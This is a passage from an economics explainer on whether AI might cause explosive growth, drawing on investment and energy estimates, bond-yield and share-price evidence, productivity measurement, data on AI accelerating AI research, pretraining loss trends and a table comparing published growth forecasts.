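They call the last case a "singularity", but 58% over seven years averages 6.8% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, the average would be well below Nordhaus's 20% threshold, though growth would be faster in the years of the jumps.

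Only the 5% comes from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty, after looking at how widely AI forecasts differ. The spending is therefore evidence that firms expect AI to add something like 0.8 percentage points a year to growth until 2030, but it provides little evidence about whether they expect explosive growth.

The 2.7-fold figure is less solid than the 5%. If half of the 2022 spending was on warehouses and offices, and that half hasn't changed since, AI productivity must have risen 4.4-fold, but from a base half as large, so the extra output is the same. The 5% depends more on the share of output that goes to capital. If that share is two thirds, which is plausible for data centers with few workers, the gain falls to about 2.6%. But the model leaves out any productivity gains in businesses that use AI, which could be larger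 than the AI sector's own output.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of share prices. If shareholders require a total return of about 8% a year, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. In the model, a 4% chance of another jump each year would produce that growth.

This is weaker evidence than the investment figures. The 8% includes an assumed 5 points of compensation for risk, and the calculation leaves out the cash that companies return to shareholders through buybacks. If dividends and buybacks together were 3% of share prices, for example, the implied growth in total payouts would be below 5%.

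### What if the firms are wrong?

The firms may be too optimistic, as many were about fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. They may also be racing, each building as though it will win most of the market. When Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each firm as though it alone would survive, the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. A race therefore still requires a large rise in productivity, but if some firms fail, the economy will end up with less AI equipment and a smaller gain in GDP.

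The firms could also be right about productivity but wrong about profits. If competition pushes the price of AI down to what it costs to run, customers will get most of the benefit. Shareholders could then lose heavily while the rest of the economy becomes more productive.

Borrowing would make a bust more damaging. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

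Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects bond sales by the largest cloud companies to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These sales would equal about 40% of the capital spending in the table. The Bank also puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, which includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies may never have to pay all of it, because a guarantee costs nothing unless someone else fails to pay.

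If AI investment fell from 2.4% of GDP to 1.2% within a year, the direct loss could reach 1.2% of GDP, not counting any damage to banks or household wealth. Growth would look weak even if AI kept improving, so a bust could hide a real gain in productivity for a while.

Wachter and Wachter point out that overbuilding does not make a technology worthless. American railroads eventually abandoned 63% of their track, but mostly decades after the building boom, and GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because track can still be useful if traffic takes decades to arrive, while AI equipment that loses 25% of its value a year has less than a third left after four years. Buildings and power connections last longer.

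### How much electricity would this take?

Wachter and Wachter convert the investment in their scenarios into electrical capacity at $12.5 billion per gigawatt. They also cite an estimate of up to $40 billion per gigawatt. At $40 billion, the same investment would buy less than a third as much capacity.

| Further jumps | AI equipment after 2030 | At $12.5 billion per gigawatt | At $40 billion per gigawatt |
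|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 trillion | 141 GW | 44 GW |
| One | $4.7 trillion | 380 GW | 119 GW |
| Two | $12.8 trillion | 1,020 GW | 319 GW |

American power stations produce roughly 500 gigawatts on average. At the lower cost, data centers in the top scenario would need twice that if they ran constantly at full power, though they would be spread around the world. The research organization RAND forecasts that data centers worldwide will need 235 gigawatts in 2030. If AI used 70% of that, it would need about 165 gigawatts, slightly more than in the lowest scenario.

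These amounts are large enough to show up in electricity statistics, one of the series that the Transformation Tracker graded as mild evidence in July. But electricity use is a better measure of the AI industry's physical size than of what AI can do. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation fell by a factor of about 10 trillion between ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, and a 2017 desktop computer. AI could therefore do much more work without a matching rise in electricity use.

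Some of the power may also come from outside the grid. SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity into orbit every year, starting as early as 2028. Solar power that satellites generate and use in space would not appear in figures for American power stations.

### Why might explosive growth raise interest rates?

If you save $1 this year, you can spend 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate after inflation. If you expect to be much richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to you then, so you will save only if r is high. When everyone expects to be richer, people save less and borrow more, which pushes r up.

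Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

c^(−γ),

where c is how much a person consumes and γ measures aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Let ρ be impatience, the extra return that people want just for waiting. Saving one more dollar makes no difference to a person's well-being when

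c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × c₁^(−γ),

where c₀ is consumption this year and c₁ is consumption next year. If consumption grows at rate g, then c₁ = (1 + g) × c₀, and the equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ.

For small rates, this is close to

r = ρ + γ × g.

The real interest rate equals impatience (ρ) plus aversion to uneven consumption (γ) times expected growth. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be about 31%.

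Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% at once and stays there, and an 80% chance that it stays at 2%. Expected growth is 7.6%, so the short formula gives an interest rate of 8.6%. That is too high, especially for long-term bonds. A bond's price depends on how much people will value its payment in each possible future. After years of explosive growth, an extra dollar would be almost worthless, but there is an 80% chance that it will be worth as much as if 2% growth were certain. The chance of explosive growth can therefore lower the bond's price by at most 20%, which adds little to the yearly return over 30 years.

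| Length of bond | Yield with no chance of explosive growth | Yield with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.8% |

Timing matters too. If explosive growth could start only after ten years, the ten-year yield in this example would not change at all.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this reasoning to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) summarizes their argument that fear of human extinction should also raise interest rates, because people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to rates. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect abundance, disaster or a mixture of the two.

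Chow and colleagues also find that, across countries, medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship. The rule has some empirical support, but nobody has tested it on anything close to explosive growth.

### What do current yields suggest?

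Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. If people discount the future at 1% a year (ρ = 1%) and each percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the real interest rate (γ = 1), that yield is consistent with expected growth of 1.7% a year, which is ordinary.

The yield is also consistent with a substantial chance of explosive growth. If the yield would otherwise have been 1.9%, a 20% chance of immediate explosive growth would raise it to about 2.7%. We can't observe what the yield would otherwise have been, and economists disagree about both ρ and γ. But if investors follow anything like the standard rule, the yield shows that they aren't nearly certain explosive growth is about to begin.

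By November, government bond yields in several advanced economies were close to their highest in two decades. The Bank of England attributes higher yields to several causes, including worries about government debt and high energy prices caused by conflict in the Middle East. It also says AI investment may be raising real interest rates worldwide by increasing demand for capital, which could happen even if nobody expected explosive growth.

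### Do bond investors react to new AI models?

Many things affect the level of yields, so Andrews and Farboodi look at how yields change around AI model releases. The July 2026 version of their paper uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. They start before the release to allow for leaks, since outside testers sometimes get a model before the public does.

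Yields on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points after the releases and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. If the releases had made investors expect much faster growth, yields should have risen.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be a coincidence by replacing the real release dates with random ones from the same years, 5,000 times. They also adjusted for testing many bonds at once. Chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time with the 30-day window.

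They then divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress, and did not change clearly around the other 13. For the 17, the probability of a coincidence was about 0.7% with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one.

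The result has held up as the sample has grown. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, October 2025) reported similar falls around releases in 2023 and 2024. The later paper's estimates for good-news releases in 2025 are in the same direction but less precise.

There are still good reasons for caution. The companies released models so often that the 30-day windows overlap heavily, and an average trading day in 2025 fell within about four of them. The regression can separate the effects of overlapping releases only if every release has much the same effect. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, all 30 would have lowered them by about three points. Yet the ten-year Treasury yield was slightly higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either other forces raised yields by more than three points, or most of the declines did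 not last.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the same method and finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All the main models in the 30-release sample are closed, so the total effect of AI news may be smaller than that sample suggests.

### Why could good news about AI lower yields?

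The fall in yields is strange under the standard rule. With γ at 2, it implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or that it lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. It is hard to see why faster AI progress would make either extreme outcome less likely.

But the rule treats everyone as one person and ignores several other effects that AI could have on bond yields.

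| What investors might expect from AI | Effect on government bond yields |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone becomes much richer | Up |
| Humanity may not survive | Up |
| Firms borrow more to build data centers | Up |
| Future incomes become less certain | Down |
| Most gains go to wealthy people who save a lot | Down |
| Faster growth makes government debt easier to repay | Down |

In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO thinks that AI may lower real rates over the next several years by encouraging precautionary saving and improving government finances, even if it eventually raises growth. Andrews and Farboodi find little role for uncertainty in a simple version of their model, which counts against the precautionary-saving explanation. Their data do not let them choose among the other explanations.

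Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would reduce America's debt from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, whereas it would stay at about 120% if growth didn't change. The lower ratio would make the debt safer, which could take 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points off the rise in yields that faster growth would otherwise cause. But if governments responded by borrowing more, the extra debt would push yields back up.

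Risk can also keep safe rates low when average growth is high. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth comes in rare jumps, and risk-averse investors value safe bonds because they pay even in the many years without a jump. If investors are moderately risk-averse, the safe rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, even when AI makes up nearly the whole economy. The extra return they demand for holding shares rises more, from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On this view, expectations of rapid growth would be easier to see in the gap between risky and safe returns than in the safe rate. But the return investors require on shares is hard to measure because nobody can observe the profits they expect.

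### Are expensive AI shares a sign of optimism?

AI companies' high share prices seem to suggest that investors expect AI to earn large profits. Chen (2026) suggests in *Hedging the Singularity* that prices could also be high because people buy the shares as insurance against losing their incomes to AI.

In Chen's main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. Dividends from AI companies rise 3.2-fold, while those from other companies rise 20%. AI shares pay best when the household most needs the money, so it will pay more for them in advance. If the yearly chance of such a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

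The insurance is incomplete because ordinary investors can't buy shares in many of the private companies that would gain most, including some that don't exist yet. If they could, most of the extra value of public AI shares would disappear. A greater risk of human extinction would also reduce that extra value, because the shares would be worthless if extinction happened.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface. In the preface, Chen acknowledges that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but it concerns whether households would want to block AI development and doesn't affect the result about share prices. The bigger limitation is that Chen chose the 1% chance to show what the model can do, rather than estimating it from the market.

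Chen's explanation reverses an assumption in Wachter and Wachter's model, where an AI boom makes typical investors richer, so shares that pay off in a boom are poor insurance and must offer a higher return. In Chen's model, the boom makes those investors poorer, so they accept a lower return on such shares. If Chen is right, inferring growth from share prices with a fixed return of 8% overestimates growth. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reacted consistently around the 30 AI model releases. This gives little support to the insurance explanation, since news of faster AI progress should have made such insurance more valuable. However, share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest effect.

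### Could rates fall to zero?

In a discussion of John Maynard Keynes in his 2017 draft, Nordhaus wrote that real interest rates and the return on capital would fall to zero as growth accelerated. Keynes had imagined that capital would become so plentiful that its owners could no longer earn much from it. If this were right, falling rates would be a sign of an approaching singularity, whereas under the standard rule and in the Transformation Tracker, rising rates are the sign.

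Nordhaus's own equations don't support this. The return on capital before wear is capital's share of income multiplied by output per unit of capital:

α × Y/K.

If capital's share of income is 40% and the capital-output ratio is 3, the return on capital is about 13%. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share approaches 100% and output per unit of capital eventually grows 10% a year. With a share of 80% and a ratio of 2, the return would be 40% and would keep rising. Keynes's outcome occurs when machines are poor substitutes for workers, so that extra machines soon add little output. A long fall in real rates would therefore not be evidence for Nordhaus's kind of singularity, though it would not rule one out if risk or heavy saving by the wealthy was holding safe rates down.

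## Could growth be changing before the official figures show it?

The official figures probably understate what AI adds to American economic growth, but apparently by tenths of a percentage point a year rather than tens of points. Firms have to reorganize before AI makes them more productive, and statisticians don't count that work or many of AI's benefits. Research also seems to be speeding up inside the companies that develop AI. That may be a more important change, but it would hardly affect GDP at first.

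### The productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up about a decade later. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that AI is now at the same stage. Messer, who runs an AI company, expects the wait to last five to eight years this time.

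Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute such delays to the changes firms must make before a new technology helps them much. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, it moves ten of them from production to cleaning up its data, rewriting its procedures and training everyone else to use AI. Its workers become 10% more productive in year 2 and 20% more productive in year 3.

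| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganizing | Output per producing worker | Measured output | Output including the reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1.1 | 99 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 120 | 120 |

The last column values the reorganization at what those ten workers could otherwise have produced. The reorganization is an investment, like a new building, but official accounts treat most such work as a running cost. Productivity therefore seems to fall 10% in year 1, although the firm has lost nothing, and to jump 21% in year 3, although the true gain is 9%. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

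Measured growth in year 2 is correct because the firm spends the same share of its effort on reorganizing as it did in year 1. The figures understate growth only while that share is rising. For uncounted reorganization to lower measured growth by one percentage point every year for five years, it would have to grow to about 5% of GDP. That is roughly twice what the five large technology firms are spending on all their equipment and buildings in 2026.

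The effect has been modest in the past. In the working-paper version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, once they count the hidden investment that goes with research, software and computers. On these estimates, official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. The researchers also found that the effect from AI was "small but growing" in 2018.

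Some newer evidence comes from individual firms. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that most industrial firms that adopted AI early had disruptions to production first and improvements later.

The delay argument is weaker support for a nearby singularity than it may seem. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) notes that the lag can last 20 to 30 years for major technologies such as electricity. If AI takes that long, the official figures are low mainly because most of the gains don't exist yet. Under the J-curve, the figures miss the investment made to produce those gains.

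### How many firms and workers use AI?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily.

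If AI made daily users 20% more productive and did nothing for anyone else, output would rise about 3%. Spread over three years, that would add about one percentage point a year to growth, a large effect for any technology but far below 20% growth. AI could still raise output much more later, but it probably hasn't already transformed the economy without anyone measuring it, because most people don't yet use it every day at work.

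Surveys like these count people and firms, though, so they could miss a great deal of work done by AI agents at a small number of firms. For example, Gallup's survey wouldn't count a thousand insurance claims that an agent handled overnight.

### Where do rented AI services go in the accounts?

GDP counts a firm's purchase of a server as investment, but national accounts usually record the fee for renting AI through the cloud as a running cost, like an electricity bill. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini and colleagues work out how this affects the statistics.

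Cloud fees usually leave total GDP unchanged, because they move both output and capital income from the customer to the provider. In the figures to 2024, income from digital capital rose mainly in software-producing industries and only modestly elsewhere. The gap narrows when Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back to the industries that pay them. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so this shows only that digital technology has spread further than the official figures suggest.

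The same omission understates the capital of firms that rent AI, which makes rented AI look like a poorer substitute for labor than it is. This matters because Nordhaus's key condition is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. Bontadini and colleagues estimate it at 0.54 in 12 countries, but their data end in 2019, when firms rented too little AI for the omission to affect the estimate much.

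The national total is too low when a firm rents computing power to build something lasting, such as an AI system trained on the firm's own records, because that spending is investment but isn't counted as such. New international accounting rules from 2025 cover some cases, including software licenses of a year or more, but not pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI.

Sales of AI services give an upper limit on the error. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI software and cloud services at $72 billion in 2025, while American GDP is a little over $30 trillion. Even if American firms had bought all these services to build lasting assets, and the accounts had omitted every dollar, measured GDP would have been only about 0.2% too low. If sales then tripled within a year and the accounts omitted all of that too, they would understate growth by about half a percentage point.

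### How fast is the price of AI falling?

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a product improves at the same price and the index doesn't reflect the improvement, measured real output is too low. AI services have no official price index, so Bontadini and colleagues built a trial one from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026.

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The price of a million tokens from a leading model fell from $45 to $21 over the three years, with a fitted decline of 24.5% a year. Bontadini and colleagues also divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. This adjusted price falls 38.5% a year, but the margin of error runs from 14% to 56% because the final calculation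 includes only 19 models.

Dividing by the score is questionable because the ECI has no natural zero. One 2024 model scores about 130, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scores 150. At the same token price, GPT-5 would count as 13% cheaper. If Epoch had labeled the same two models 30 and 50, GPT-5 would count as 40% cheaper, with no change in what either model can do. Bontadini and colleagues' figures are also not quite consistent. They put the adjusted price at about $8 by March 2026, but their growth rates for the ECI imply that scores rose by only about a third, which would make the price $16.

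A more natural method is to track the price of a given level of ability. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 cost $1.37 per million tokens in January 2025. Bontadini and colleagues leave it out of their trend because its maker priced it to break into the market. On their figures, it was more capable than GPT-4, which had cost $45 per million tokens less than two years earlier. That is a fall of about 85% a year, though this figure is somewhat exaggerated because models like R1 write long chains of reasoning and so use more tokens for each answer.

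Whichever rate is right, the effect on GDP is small. Businesses buy most AI services as running costs, and there the error cancels out because statisticians underestimate both what the AI provider produces and what its customers use up. The error doesn't cancel out when consumers buy AI services. AI applications, many of them sold to businesses, had worldwide sales of about $19 billion in 2025. If US consumers had bought all of them, and the statistics had missed the whole price fall, measured growth would be too low by about 0.03 percentage points if prices fell 38.5% a year, and by perhaps 0.2 points if they fell 85%.

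The errors could become important later. Bontadini and colleagues project worldwide AI software sales of about $1.9 trillion by 2035, though they stress that this figure is very uncertain.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

If you ask a free chatbot a tax question instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200 and the chatbot's answer isn't counted. If you then spend the $200 on something else, GDP returns to where it was, although you now have both the advice and whatever you bought. Free chatbot help with homework, home repairs or a worrying medical symptom is also missing from the figures.

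*AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that better quality, convenience and personalization are valuable to consumers but hard to measure. The economist Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics, according to Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026).

Even if Spence is right about people's lives, the official growth figures could still be roughly right. If 100 million Americans each got $1,000 a year of uncounted benefit from AI, the total would be $100 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP. If that benefit had built up over three years, true growth would have been about 0.1 percentage points higher each year. The benefit could be several times larger without changing the picture much.

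### How much would the figures have to miss?

If statisticians always missed a tenth of output, they would still measure growth correctly, because the missing tenth would grow at the same rate as the rest. Faster growth would stay hidden only if the missing share kept rising. The table shows how much of the economy would be missing if measured growth stayed at 2% a year while true growth was higher.

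| True growth | Missing after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| 20% | 15% | 56% | 80% |

Official figures could conceivably miss one percentage point of growth for a few years if reorganization, free services and unnoticed improvements all grew quickly at once. Missing growth of 20% is much less plausible, because the figures would have to omit about $5.4 trillion of American output in the first year, or some $16,000 per person, and more than twice as much in the second. Statisticians also have payroll and tax records, so nearly all of the missing output would have to be things people got free or improvements nobody priced. Nordhaus looked for hidden productivity growth in the industries that buy information technology and found no general acceleration up to 2014.

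### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Growth might change first at AI companies, because they use their own systems heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents finish research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the main results and gives similar figures from Anthropic.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
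|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development work led by its model Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

Part of the rise comes from researchers learning which jobs agents do well and delegating more of those, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. The rate also varies widely by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic's measure is looser than OpenAI's, since Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work under human supervision,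 and Claude supplies some of the ratings.

Use of agents has grown even faster than their success. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), valued the median researcher's use of agents at a little over $600 a day in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400. But high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' work, and people still set the priorities. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' judgment. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited those ideas to people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

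These figures don't measure how much faster research is going. If writing code takes 40% of a project and waiting for experiments takes the other 60%, an agent that codes instantly makes the project only 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, and names computing power and the tasks hardest to automate as the likely bottlenecks.

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, an outside research organization that evaluates AI systems. It examined internal evidence at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, what used to be a year's progress takes a little over six months. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR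 had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and both organizations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. Progress may also be slower on vaguer tasks.

### A break in the pretraining trend

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers measure how well it does this by its loss,

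loss = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one quarter, the loss is 1.39. If p is always one half, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 and 2 in these cases: the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four, or two, equally likely tokens.

In November, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has fallen 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. Perplexity fell roughly 2% a year in the first period and has fallen roughly 14% a year since.

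AI could have caused the break by speeding up research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the ideas it had accumulated at once. This fits the earlier record, in which the loss barely changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small.

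A falling loss is also an incomplete guide to what models can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice solving problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve in December, warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect this stage.

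Two broad indexes of capability, the ECI and MCI, show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Until someone settles this, the evidence better supports a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress than a sevenfold increase.

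### From faster research to GDP

Even a true sevenfold increase in the pace of research would barely affect GDP at first, because statisticians value most of the research that companies do for themselves by what it costs. If AI lets a laboratory make seven years of discoveries in one year on the same budget, the national accounts will show one year's worth of research.

The discoveries start to add to output when they lead to something people buy or that makes other firms more productive. The laboratory has to turn a better model into a reliable product, and its customers have to rebuild their work around it, which is the period of adjustment the J-curve describes. After that, output depends on the tasks AI still can't do, such as pouring concrete. Even the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years includes some automation outside software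 research.

These steps could take a decade, or much less if AI agents can do the reorganizing too. Nobody has good evidence on that yet. The speed at which firms adopted earlier technologies may be a poor guide, because a computer couldn't help a firm work out how to use it.

### Early signs against direct ones

Measures of AI research could give years more warning than GDP, but they are much easier to misread. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that growth will pass 20% a year within a decade. Faster AI research might come first in 90% of the futures where that happens, and it might also occur in 45% of those where it doesn't, because bottlenecks elsewhere could hold growth back. Seeing faster AI research should raise your estimate to about 18%. Two years of 10% productivity growth might occur at some point in 90% of the futures with explosive growth and in only 1% of the others. Seeing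 that should raise your estimate from 10% to about 91%, but much of the warning time would be gone by then.

The percentages are invented. People who take weak links less seriously would choose a number well below 45%, and they would then be right to react more strongly to the figures from OpenAI and METR.

Another weakness of the early measures is that they come from a few companies that decide what to publish and benefit when investors believe progress is fast. The companies also have reasons to withhold information, as Anthropic's redactions show, so the measures could overstate or understate progress. GDP has many faults, but the people who compile it have no commercial interest in how fast AI appears to be progressing.

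Disappointing results from AI laboratories would be easier to interpret. With the same invented percentages, the chance of explosive growth would drop from 10% to about 2% if AI research failed to speed up over the decade. Most routes to a growth singularity require faster research or far more capable machines, so a long stall in AI progress would be strong evidence against explosive growth, whatever GDP was doing at the time.

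## What do economists and AI researchers forecast, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to more than 25 points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 of them. Some come from Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, and economists writing for the European Central Bank (ECB). Others come from academic economists: Daron Acemoglu; Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek; and Korinek and Suh. The list also includes a forecast from Epoch AI's GATE model.

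| Forecast | Date | What AI adds to | Method | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | US TFP | Cost savings by task | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | US GDP | Cost savings by task | 0.15 |
| IMF | April 2025 | European productivity | Cost savings by task | 0.2 |
| ECB | March 2025 | Euro area TFP | Cost savings by task | 0.3 |
| OECD | December 2024 | US TFP | Cost savings by task, plus links between industries | 0.25–0.6 |
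| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Productivity | Cost savings by task; comparison with electricity and computers | 0.7–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US labor productivity | Share of work AI could replace or assist | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | US productivity | Assumed gains in mental work and innovation | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Output | Growth model with full automation within 20 years | 16 |
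| GATE | March 2025 | World output | Model of investment in computing power | 27 |

Cunningham lists growth of 18% for Korinek and Suh and 30% for GATE. Those are total growth rates, so the table shows them minus the growth we would expect anyway. The rows still aren't perfectly comparable. A gain in TFP usually raises output per worker by more, because firms invest in response, and Aghion and Bunel multiply the TFP gain by about 1.5 to allow for this.

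The low forecasts share many inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The ECB and IMF both use Acemoglu's method, and the IMF also uses his main numbers almost unchanged. The Bank for International Settlements has a higher forecast, which Cunningham lists at 2.5 points a year, but it also borrowed an input. Its economists started by assuming 1.5 points of extra productivity growth, a figure they took partly from Goldman Sachs.

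A model's output isn't always its builder's forecast. Cunningham's list quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

### The task-based formula

Suppose a task costs the economy $5 of every $100 it spends, and AI makes the task a fifth cheaper. The economy can now produce the same things for $99, a gain of about 1%. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives

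The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of tasks AI could affect, multiplied by the share of those tasks worth automating, the saving on labor costs, and labor's share of costs.

Acemoglu uses this formula, as do Aghion and Bunel. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows their inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
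|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The answers differ by a factor of ten, although no input differs by more than a factor of three, because the formula multiplies the inputs. On a log scale, about half of the gap comes from different inputs for how much work AI could affect, and a third from different inputs for how much of that work would be worth automating.

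Acemoglu thinks his own figure may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53% to account for harder tasks. But his estimates of what AI could do, and which uses would be profitable, come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete long pieces of work.

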